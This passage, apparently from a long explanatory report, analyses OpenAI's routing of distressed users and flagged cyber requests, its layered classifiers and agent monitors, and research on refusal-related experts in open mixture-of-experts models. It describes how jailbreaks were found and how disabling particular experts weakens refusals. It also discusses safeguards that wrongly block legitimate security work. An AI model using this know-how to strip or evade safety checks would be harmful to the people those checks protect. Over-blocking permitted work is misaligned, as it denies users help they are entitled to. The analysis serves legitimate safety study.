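| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

None of these four reductions lies between 65% and 80%, and the addendum doesn't show how OpenAI arrived at that range. The comparison also favours the October version, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly rather than the October version's failures. Even so, a rise as large as 27% to 93% is good evidence that the October version responds more safely to signs of psychosis or mania.

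The evidence for the routing change is weaker. Reasoning models answered these messages until October, and the addendum has no scores for those models, so it can't show whether the switch to Instant made the answers safer or only faster.

The addendum also gives no error rates for the router. OpenAI tested the models' answers, not whether the router would have picked the right model. If the router catches a share *r* of the messages that need the careful model, the overall share of unacceptable answers to such messages is

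$$r f_{\text{careful}} + (1-r) f_{\text{other}}$$

where the two *f* terms are the failure rates of the careful model and of the one the user had selected. Suppose these are 7.4% and 72.7%, the October and August rates on the psychosis and mania set. If the router catches 90% of the messages, 13.9% of them get an unacceptable answer, and more than half of those failures come from the tenth that the router missed. If it catches only half, the figure rises to 40%. Real failure rates should be much lower than those on deliberately hard tests, but a good careful model still can't help with messages it never receives.

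### Whether the router still exists

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for distressed users in late 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the general router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, who now get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. That doesn't establish that OpenAI also stopped routing for safety. But the October arrangement can't have survived in its original form, because the model that received the rerouted messages was among those OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to its release notes, these included GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5, Instant and Thinking.

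OpenAI's later safety tests concentrate on the models that most people use. If the default model handles distress well, a router does little harm by missing a sensitive message. In August 2026, OpenAI measured mental health safety at its models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests of conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may harm themselves or others. It also describes *safety context*, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

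### Cyber requests to a less capable model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous abilities. A High model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and was taking a precaution.

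OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that requests flagged as high-risk went to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Classifiers flagged requests that showed signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that they might occasionally flag legitimate security work, or work unrelated to security. It gave no false positive rate and said only that it expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

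OpenAI initially applied the checks to accounts but planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. If one of a developer's 200 daily requests is mistaken for an attack, a check on requests sends only that one to the weaker model, while a check on accounts can also downgrade all later requests until the developer verifies their identity.

OpenAI began rerouting requests before it began notifying users. Notices appeared first in a test version of Codex's command-line program, and OpenAI promised them for its other Codex programs within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber describes noticing on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,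 another user complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out. These posts are evidence that some switches happened without notice, but they don't establish how many did or how many switches were mistakes.

According to the GPT-5.6 system card, users can easily retry prompts on a lower-capability model in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI offered this option because the new safeguards could get in the way of harmless users. It estimates that the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than earlier ones. Because this activity is only potentially harmful, the added blocks could include a great deal of legitimate work.

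### The layers around GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its safeguards extend those of GPT-5.6, and the first safeguard is the model's own refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts that it considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests that it would normally answer.

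A cascade then screens every conversation. Fast classifiers, some of which use Astra's activations, first check whether the topic is cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If any classifier flags the conversation, a language model trained for this purpose determines which kind of harm, if any, the answer falls under and blocks high-risk answers.

Escalating a conversation on any single flag reduces misses at the first stage. If two classifiers each independently missed 10% of cyber conversations, both would miss only 1%. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the real benefit is smaller.

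In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model writes. If a classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops displaying text while a separate check examines it. The answer then resumes or ends. If the classifier raised a false alarm and the second check is right, the user sees only a short pause. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra. It has to train them separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

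An attacker can also divide a project into steps that look harmless individually. OpenAI therefore uses automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get further automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban them.

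For models rated High or Critical, OpenAI may also temporarily limit API access while it reviews suspicious activity. Companies with many customers can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole application. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" and may restrict valuable defensive work.

A different monitor checks whether Astra itself is doing something the user didn't authorise, such as transferring private data. It examines the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

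### Published test results

Without any classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in a test of cyber jailbreaks (95% interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9–64.1%). But OpenAI generated these prompts with models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so training on that attacker's prompts does not explain why Astra refused them.

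Astra averaged a safety score of 0.970 on cyber requests from ordinary chat traffic, slightly below Sol's 0.983. The improvement therefore seems to be mainly in resistance to jailbreaks.

OpenAI also tested the model together with its safeguards. Jailbreaks known from earlier testing produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working exploits. But new automated searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

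Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which consider both how much prohibited help a jailbreak provides and how much it degrades the model's abilities. The testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they received feedback on which stage had blocked them. However, a jailbreak that did not meet OpenAI's criteria could still be useful to someone.

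SecureBio, an outside non-profit research organisation, tested Astra's biology safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share it missed by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. On these figures, the new system is stricter, but it isn't clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

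### Wider access for vetted defenders

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Security researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

For Astra, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Individual members have to turn on additional account security, because a thief who took over an approved account would get its permissions. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

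Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For cyber red-teaming, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, many of them beyond Daybreak Blue's purpose, it fully completed only 3.5%.

OpenAI deliberately reserves some of this work for vetted users, so the low rates under standard access aren't mainly classifier errors. Defenders who haven't been verified still don't get help with that work.

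### What a mistake costs in each direction

If the distress router moves someone by mistake, they get one answer from a model they didn't choose. The answer may be slower or have a different tone, which some users disliked, but it will usually still meet their need. But if the cyber classifiers flag a security engineer by mistake, the engineer loses the ability they chose the model for, and when checks apply to whole accounts, that loss can last much longer than one message.

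When the distress router misses someone in distress, that user is at risk, although the model they selected may still respond well. An attacker missed by the cyber classifiers puts other people at risk, because the attacker gets the stronger model's help unless that model refuses or another safeguard intervenes.

Unlike attackers, most people in distress aren't trying to evade a router, although users fond of GPT-4o had a reason to avoid emotional language.

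Telling an attacker about a switch helps them test the classifier, whereas telling a distressed user reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker. OpenAI nevertheless added notices for cyber rerouting, while Turley said ChatGPT would tell users only if they asked. A notice might feel like a diagnosis to someone already upset, but careful wording could reduce that problem.

OpenAI can make the router for users in distress unnecessary by training its default model to respond as well as the more careful model. It can't make the cyber fallback unnecessary this way, because the fallback relies on the weaker model being unable to carry out serious attacks. As long as the stronger model can carry them out, OpenAI has to refuse some requests, send them elsewhere or find out who is asking.

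## Where refusal sits in open mixture-of-experts models

Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI decided where to put their classifiers and request routers, but nobody assigns refusal to particular experts in an MoE model. Ordinary training could still make refusal depend on a few of them. Researchers who have looked for such experts in open models disagree about whether they exist, partly because they count different things.

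### How SAFEx looks for safety experts

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, start with three groups of prompts: harmful requests from public safety benchmarks, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. They run a model on each group and record which experts the token router picks. An expert's activity on a set of prompts *X* is the share of tokens that it processes:

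$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{i} n_i(e)}{\sum_{i} T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens recorded for prompt *i*, and $n_i(e)$ is how many of them went to expert *e*.

An expert's rank depends partly on which prompts are used, so the researchers draw several random subsets of the prompts, rank the experts on each, and keep only those near the top every time. If the three most active experts are A, B and C in one subset and A, B and D in another, they keep only A and B.

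SAFEx then sorts the remaining experts into two groups. Experts highly active on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks are called *detection* experts, because both kinds of request contain harmful content. Experts highly active only on the plain requests, which the model usually refuses, are called *control* experts and supposedly produce the refusal. SAFEx calls both groups safety-critical, whereas RASA, a repair method, uses that term for experts that are unusually active when a jailbreak succeeds.

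Neither rule uses the harmless prompts. An expert that handles punctuation in every kind of text would be activated often by both kinds of harmful request, so it would count as a detection expert. Lai and colleagues observe that expert activity on harmless prompts resembles activity on plain harmful ones. They also trained linear probes on the detection experts' outputs to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and these outperformed probes trained on randomly chosen neighbouring experts. The detection experts' outputs therefore carry information about harm, but probes on frequently activated experts might do better at any classification task because those experts process more of each prompt.

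The rule for control experts has a different weakness because its counts include tokens in the model's answer, and refusals use different words from other answers. An expert that only helps to phrase apologies could qualify even if earlier layers had already determined that the model would refuse.

### What happens without the control experts

Lai and colleagues tested whether the control experts cause refusals. They disabled those experts, so the token router had to pick others, and reran the plain harmful requests. The table's last column gives the refusal rate on jailbreaks with every expert available.

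| Model | Control experts disabled | Share of selectable experts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Refusal rates fell by 20 to 22 percentage points in every model. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test prompts. With that many prompts, the drops are too large to be due to chance. But each model still refused about three-quarters as often as before, so most refusals didn't depend on these experts.

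The experiment lacks an important control: disabling equally busy experts chosen at random. The closest test used the method without its resampling step to select 15 experts in Qwen3, and disabling them lowered refusals by only 7 points. This suggests that the choice of experts matters, at least in that model. The small shares in the table also understate the size of the intervention, because the method picks experts that process more tokens than average.

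### A more diffuse picture of Mixtral

Siddiky found much less separation in Mixtral. He classed 216 of its 256 experts as shared, meaning that each one's portion of the selections in its layer differed by less than 5 percentage points between harmful and harmless prompts. Of the rest, 22 were selected more often for harmless prompts and 18 for harmful ones. Some of those 40 differences are probably due to chance, given how few prompts he used.

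The router also spread its selections across many experts. The 174 most-used experts accounted for 80% of selections on harmful prompts, compared with 176 on harmless ones. If the router had used all experts equally, 205 would have accounted for that share.

Siddiky then suppressed five experts and compared the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts before and after. The number of restricted responses, in which the model refused or gave no meaningful help, fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen responses went from restricted to unrestricted, and eight went the other way. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

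In a second run, he chose the five experts by how strongly the router's weights for them affected the model's prediction error. Restricted responses fell from 34 to 22: 15 responses changed from restricted to unrestricted and 3 changed the other way, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. This is better evidence of an effect than the first run gave. But the unmodified model gave 24 restricted responses in the first run and 34 in the second, a difference as large as the first run's effect and nearly as large as the second's.

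In both runs, the suppressed experts were ones more active on *harmless* prompts. If refusals came from the experts most active on harmful prompts, suppressing these other experts should have made little difference. Perhaps suppressing any influential experts disrupts what the model learned in refusal training. This could also explain part of the SAFEx result, but neither study tested it by suppressing randomly chosen experts.

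The two studies also report different refusal rates for the intact Mixtral. It refused 70.8% of the harmful requests in SAFEx, while Siddiky counted 24% to 34% of responses as restricted. Their prompts or grading standards must differ greatly, so the effect sizes they report aren't directly comparable.

### Many small experts or a few large ones

Where refusal sits may depend on the model's architecture. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They counted how often the router ranked each expert first for the last five tokens of a prompt. In gpt-oss and OLMoE, most experts ranked first about equally often on both sets, but a few showed large differences. Mixtral had no obvious group of experts with such differences.

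They summarised the pattern with entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

$$H = -\sum_e p_e \log p_e$$

Low entropy here means a few experts account for most of the difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39 if four experts have equal shares $p_e$, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The table averages the published values over three settings, one without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and two with a system prompt containing safety instructions.

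| Model | Parameters per expert | Entropy, first choices only | Entropy, all picked experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.9 million | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.3 million | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 176 million | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's few large experts had to handle varied work, while in models with many small experts, some could specialise. This is plausible, but a comparison of three models that also differ in their training data can't establish it. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the results, since OLMoE has smaller and more numerous experts than gpt-oss but spreads the difference more evenly.

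The SAFEx results offer some indirect support. Disabling twelve experts in Qwen3 reduced refusals slightly more than disabling two in Mixtral, even though the twelve held only about 0.19% of Qwen3's parameters and the two held about 0.75% of Mixtral's.

Much of the apparent concentration also disappears when the count includes every expert the router picks, not only its first choice. The entropy for gpt-oss rises by 38%, because the router weights its chosen experts almost equally. On average, the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. If the four weights are evenly spaced, the first expert contributes about 26% of the mix and the fourth about 24%, so counting only first choices ignores nearly three-quarters of what the experts contribute.

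Safety can evidently also depend on shared experts, which a count of the router's choices leaves out because the router doesn't select them. *SEAL* (2026) reports that after safety training on Qwen1.5's MoE model, 11.7% of harmful attacks still succeeded when the training changed only the shared experts, compared with 24.6% when it changed a similar number of parameters in the top-ranked routed experts.

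### Whether routing follows harm or subject

Harmful test prompts tend to be about weapons, fraud or hacking, while harmless ones may ask for a translation or a recipe. An expert that responds to chemical terms will then look like a safety expert, even though it would be just as active on chemistry homework.

In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmfulness from topic by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. For example, a request for a plan to hack a government database became a request for a plan to protect one. They compared the router's scores using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

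| Prompts compared | Divergence in routing |
|---|---|
| Harmful request and its harmless rewrite | 0.10 |
| Two random harmless requests from the rewritten set | 0.23 |
| Two random harmful requests | 0.24 |
| Harmful requests and coding requests | 0.52 |
| Harmful requests and translation requests | 0.71 |

The routing of two random harmful requests differed more than twice as much as the routing of a harmful request and its harmless version. This is good evidence that comparing unmatched prompts mostly measures differences in subject and wording. The gap probably overstates this effect, because the matched pairs also share many words, and identical words in similar positions tend to go to the same experts.

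Zhang and colleagues also gave models a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight experts each answer used most in each layer. The two answers shared 7.92 of the eight in gpt-oss-20b, 7.84 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.18 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Refusals of two different requests shared fewer, between 5.34 and 6.71. A model can apparently refuse or comply using almost the same experts.

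These averages don't rule out the control experts reported in SAFEx. A difference of 0.82 experts per layer in Qwen3 adds up to about 39 over its 48 layers, and SAFEx disabled only 12. Swapping an expert on one decisive token would also hardly affect a ranking based on the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude experts tied to particular behaviour.

### Busy experts and important experts

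An expert's activity is also a poor predictor of its effect on refusals. Marbut and colleagues intervened on individual experts and measured how much this weakened refusals. The correlation between that effect and an expert's difference in routing frequency ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across nine combinations of model and system prompt. Gpt-oss was the only model in which intervening on experts with large routing differences worked better than intervening on randomly chosen ones. The researchers suggest that their routing counts may identify experts that detect harm instead of those that produce refusals, which would be consistent with the two groups of experts in SAFEx.

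An expert may also do several unrelated jobs. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) broke down the activations of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE into narrow features, such as a specific topic or grammatical construction. For each expert in a late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into about 11 clusters, compared with 17 for a random assignment and the single cluster expected if each expert had one coherent subject.

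Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this mixture. First, unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Second, the penalty that spreads tokens across experts also pushes text on one subject towards several of them.

Other studies suggest that experts specialise only partly by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews earlier work in which routing matched human subject categories only weakly. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in OLMoE's late layers mainly perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does find some subject preference, identifying experts in which one domain has more than its usual share of specialised neurons.

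A "refusal expert" may therefore make typical refusal phrases more likely and also handle several things unrelated to safety. Disabling this expert would weaken refusals, but that wouldn't show that it detects harmful requests.

The evidence suggests that in some models, refusal depends disproportionately on a small number of experts. There is little evidence that a distinct group of experts handles safety and little else. A better test would use harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic, and compare the suspected experts with randomly chosen experts that process as many tokens.

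### Why concentration threatens consistency

Sun and colleagues also report models in which safety relies on a few experts. In these models, an unusually phrased request may be routed to other experts even though it is just as risky. Losing one expert would matter less if many contributed to refusal.

Lai and colleagues found that the most heavily used experts changed when they rewrote harmful requests as jailbreaks. This doesn't establish that the change made the jailbreaks work. They defined control experts as ones that were not consistently heavily used on jailbreaks, so the definition partly explains why those experts were missing there.

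The size of the drops suggests that routing explains at most part of the jailbreaks' effect. Jailbreaks lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by 48 points, while disabling the control experts lowered it by 22. In Mixtral, the two drops were much closer, at 24 and 20 points.

The researchers also argue that MoE models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than ordinary ones, citing a Qwen3 model without experts whose refusal rate fell by only 28 points. But that model uses about 32 billion parameters on every token, compared with 3.3 billion for the MoE version, so the difference may have little to do with experts.

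Work by Lai and colleagues, along with several studies reviewed by Marbut and colleagues, shows that people with access to a model's internals can exploit the concentration of refusal in certain experts. Ordinary users don't control the routing directly, but their wording can affect it. None of these studies measured how often an innocent change, such as a translation or a longer introduction, moves a request away from those experts.

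### How other people's requests can affect routing

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a *batch*. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the router still picks experts for each token independently. Some methods give up this independence to run faster.

Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, start from the fact that loading an expert's weights often takes longer than using them. Qwen3 picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, so a batch of 16 tokens needs about 82 different experts if usage is even. Their method reduces that number in two steps:

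1. Each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts, whatever else is in the batch.
2. It fills its remaining places only with experts that the server must already load for other tokens.

Suppose each token keeps its top five experts, and its sixth choice is an expert that supports refusal. If usage is even, there is about a 45% chance that one of the other 15 tokens has already made the server load that expert. The same request could then run with or without the refusal expert, depending on what other people asked.

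*XShare* (2026) adds up the router's scores across the batch and selects experts for the batch as a whole. Other systems limit how many tokens an expert may process and drop the excess. Developers use such limits mainly in training. *RankLane* (2026) reports that dropping a token's assignment to an expert at inference changes the model's output.

Batch size can matter even without these methods. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many requests they process together. *IsoMoE* (2026) explains that this can change a model's output even when the model always picks the most likely next token. These tiny differences can swap two experts whose scores are almost equal.

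The effect on refusals could be negligible, since a token's top-ranked experts usually matter most. Oncescu and colleagues cut the time spent in Qwen3-30B's MoE layers by 39% with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But they measured accuracy on math, science and programming problems, which don't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

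## Experts built for safety on purpose

In ordinary MoE models, refusal may come to depend on certain experts without anyone planning it. A developer can also add experts to a finished model and choose each one's purpose in advance. One recent design produces safe answers using experts trained only on harmful answers.

### Adapters and a gate

The added experts are usually small *low-rank adapters*, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer freezes the original model and trains only the adapters and a gate that mixes them. The output of a layer then becomes

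$$h = Wx + \sum_i g_i \, B_i A_i x$$

Here *x* is the token's vector and *W* is a frozen weight matrix, so *Wx* is what the original model would have computed. The matrix $A_i$ compresses *x* to a short list of numbers, and $B_i$ expands that list back to full length. The result is expert *i*'s correction to the original output, and the gate's weight $g_i$ sets how much of it the layer adds.

The compression keeps the experts small. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter that compresses *x* to 32 numbers has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many.

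Suppose that a higher output makes a refusal more likely, and that *Wx* contributes 0, a safety adapter 2 and a helpfulness adapter −3. The output is 0.9 with gate weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, but −1.1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.7. The adapters are the same in both cases, so the change in gate weights alone makes a refusal less likely.

The original layer always runs, much like a shared expert, so adapters can change how the model uses its knowledge but don't remove any of it.

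### Mixing caution with helpfulness

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this idea in *MoGU*. They trained one adapter to comply with every instruction, including harmful ones, and another to refuse every instruction, including harmless ones. They called the results the glad responder and the unwilling responder. The training set had only 600 instructions, half of them harmful.

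The researchers froze both responders and trained a gate to give more weight to the glad responder on harmless instructions and to the unwilling one on harmful instructions. Part of the training loss adds up how far the two weights are from their targets. For a harmful instruction, the targets are 0 for glad and 1 for unwilling, so with weights of 0.2 and 0.7, this part of the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

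The mixture operates only for the first few tokens of an answer, and the original model writes the rest. This saves time, and the opening words largely determine whether an answer is a refusal. But if an answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later, the only safeguard is the original model's training.

In *MoGU V2*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) put gates only in layers whose activations clearly separate harmful from harmless instructions, typically the deeper ones. This cut the number of added parameters by nearly half. They also trained some of the original model's attention weights together with the gates, so that the two could adapt to each other.

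Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used less extreme experts in *MidPO*. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the researchers trained a safety adapter and a helpfulness adapter on pairs of answers in which one was safer or more helpful than the other. They then froze both adapters and trained a gate on pairs chosen to reward answers that were both helpful and safe.

The table shows how often each version's answers scored higher than Alpaca's on Do-Not-Answer, a public set of unsafe questions. The figures for fixed weights and the single model are calculated from the differences Qi and colleagues report.

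| Version | Safer than Alpaca | More helpful than Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Safety expert alone | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Helpfulness expert alone | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| Both experts, fixed weights of 0.5 | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| One model trained on the gate's data, no experts | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Both experts with the trained gate | 88.7% | 70.3% |

Replacing the gate with fixed weights lowered scores by 19 points on safety and 14 on helpfulness. But a single model trained on the same data, without separate experts, came within about 4 points of the gated model on safety and 3 on helpfulness, so ordinary training can achieve most of what the gate does.

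These figures come from two reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The researchers had also used them to train the experts, so GPT-4o is a more independent grader. Across three test sets, MidPO led an earlier method, Safe RLHF, on helpfulness by 16 points when the reward models graded the answers and by 7 points when GPT-4o did. The headline win rates of 86.15% for safety and 63.09% for helpfulness average both kinds of grading. Two of the three test sets contain only unsafe questions, so these averages are a weak measure of over-refusal.

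### An expert for each step of an answer

Liu, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)*, divided the work by step instead of by goal. Their model analyses the question, writes guidance for a safe answer and then answers. Each of these three steps has its own expert, which is an adapter, and a shared adapter runs alongside it with equal weight. In a fourth step, the model checks whether an answer is safe, but the researchers used this step only to build the training data, so it has no expert.

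In MoTE, the model writes a marker to open each step, and that marker, rather than a gate that scores tokens, determines which adapter runs. The model can skip steps on questions it treats as easy, and about 28% of the 6,000 training examples had no analysis step. A harmful question that looks easy could therefore get an answer without any analysis.

On a public test of harmful conversations, training raised an "uncensored" 7-billion-parameter model's share of harmless answers from 48.7% to 94.5%. The trained model also complied with 83% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, compared with 76% for the best earlier methods of this type. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2% on the first test and 92% on the XSTest questions, close to the 97.8% and 93% of OpenAI's o1.

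Most of the improvement comes from the steps, and little from the experts. Prompting the original model to go through analysis and guidance raised the share of harmless responses to 90.2%. Training one ordinary adapter on the same examples gave 90.9%, and using separate adapters added another 3.6 points. Without the shared adapter, the share fell to 87.5%, lower than with the single adapter. Liu and colleagues conclude that the steps partly conflict in training but still need to exchange information.

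### Experts trained on harmful answers

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, introduced SafeMoE, a method that uses harmful answers as raw material. An unrelated fine-tuning method has the same name, so SafeMoE-LoRAExpert is a clearer label for this one. The aim is to replace blanket refusals with answers that are both safe and useful. If a factory owner asks how to dump wastewater into a river unnoticed, the model should explain that this is illegal and suggest cheaper ways to treat the water.

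Training has two stages:

1. The researchers take unsafe answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and sort them by category of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs and weapons. They train one adapter on each category while the original model, Mistral-7B, stays frozen.
2. They freeze the adapters and train only the gate, using 800 safe and informative answers from GPT-4. These cover four categories, with 200 answers each. GPT-4 refused about 75% of the time, so the researchers had to keep asking.

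Like an ordinary token router, the gate picks two adapters for each token at every layer. It uses only the token's vector and gets no separate signal that a request is harmful. There are versions with 4, 10 and 18 adapters.

Only these learned choices can stop an unsafe expert from dominating the answer. The two weights always add up to 1, so the gate can't turn the adapters off. The design has no safe expert and no check on the finished answer. The original model offers little protection either. GPT-4o judged only 17.4% of its answers to the test questions safe.

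The researchers also tried using one adapter at a time. When the gate picked an adapter for each token and used it in every layer, 84% of answers were safe. When it picked one adapter for the whole answer, the model produced unsafe text, evidently because an adapter used alone reproduces what it learned from its training data.

With the usual two adapters per token, the 18-adapter version gave safe answers 90.8% of the time. Its safe answers scored 8.1 out of 10 for informativeness, compared with 5.6 for the original model's. On two public sets of harmful requests, 97.2% of its answers were safe on AdvBench and 82.5% on HarmBench. Oyster-I, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to give safe and constructive answers, scored 80.5% on AdvBench and 75.4% on HarmBench.

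An automated jailbreak method succeeded on 1% of HarmBench requests and 25% of a sample from PKU-SafeRLHF. Against a conventionally fine-tuned Mistral model, it succeeded on 42% and 62%, respectively. Three people checked 76 of the answers that GPT-4o had labeled safe and, on average, disagreed with the label less than 2% of the time.

The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions written to provoke refusals, the share of answers judged safe rose from 55.8% to 87.1%, and informativeness rose from 4.1 to 7.0. On XSTest's harmless questions, the share judged safe fell from 89.8% to 87%, while informativeness rose from 3.8 to 6.0.

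These figures are not refusal rates. The grader counted a refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. The informativeness scores suggest that most answers were more than refusals, but these scores are averages, so a sizeable minority could still have been only refusals. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge some loss on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

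### Whether the unsafe data is needed

Hashemzadeh and colleagues argue that developers should keep unsafe data because it contains detailed knowledge of each subject and is much easier to get than good safe answers. They tested this by replacing the unsafe experts with others and by fine-tuning Mistral without any experts. The table averages their results over the four categories that had safe examples.

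| Version | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 800 safe answers | 16.0% | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 8,000 safe answers | 74.0% | 6.5 |
| Four experts trained on refusals | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Four experts trained on medicine, finance and similar subjects | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Four experts trained on unsafe answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Four experts trained on 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |

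The results depend on what the experts have learned. A gate trained on the same 800 examples could not produce informative answers from experts that had learned only to refuse, or safe answers from experts on medicine and finance.

But experts trained on safe answers did better than those trained on unsafe ones, in both safety and informativeness. The argument for unsafe data is therefore that it takes fewer answers, since the safe experts used ten times as many. The researchers didn't test safe experts trained on only 800 answers, so it's unclear whether they needed the larger set.

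Results on other subjects count against the claim that the model's answers draw on unsafe knowledge of each subject. The four-expert version had no expert and no safe examples for the other 15 categories in the results, which include animal abuse and human trafficking, so its answers there should have been worse if the claim were true. Instead, 87.3% were safe, compared with 83.5% in the four categories it had experts for, and they were about as informative.

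Some categories overlap, such as economic and white-collar crime, but that can't easily explain the whole result. In the 18-adapter version, the gate also used a few experts, including those for national security and sexual content, on many unrelated subjects. The researchers suggest that these experts had broader training data and learned more general patterns.

A simpler explanation is that the unsafe experts taught the model to answer this type of question at length, and the gate then steered the answers towards safe content. The published sample answers are useful mostly because they suggest lawful alternatives, such as streaming services for someone who asks for sites with pirated films. The model is unlikely to have learned such suggestions from harmful answers. Training experts on detailed answers to ordinary questions would be a good test of this explanation, but the study did not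 include any such experts.

MoTE also suggests that safe answers may not be expensive to produce. The researchers got its 6,000 training examples from the model they were training, by prompting it to analyse each question before writing a safe answer.

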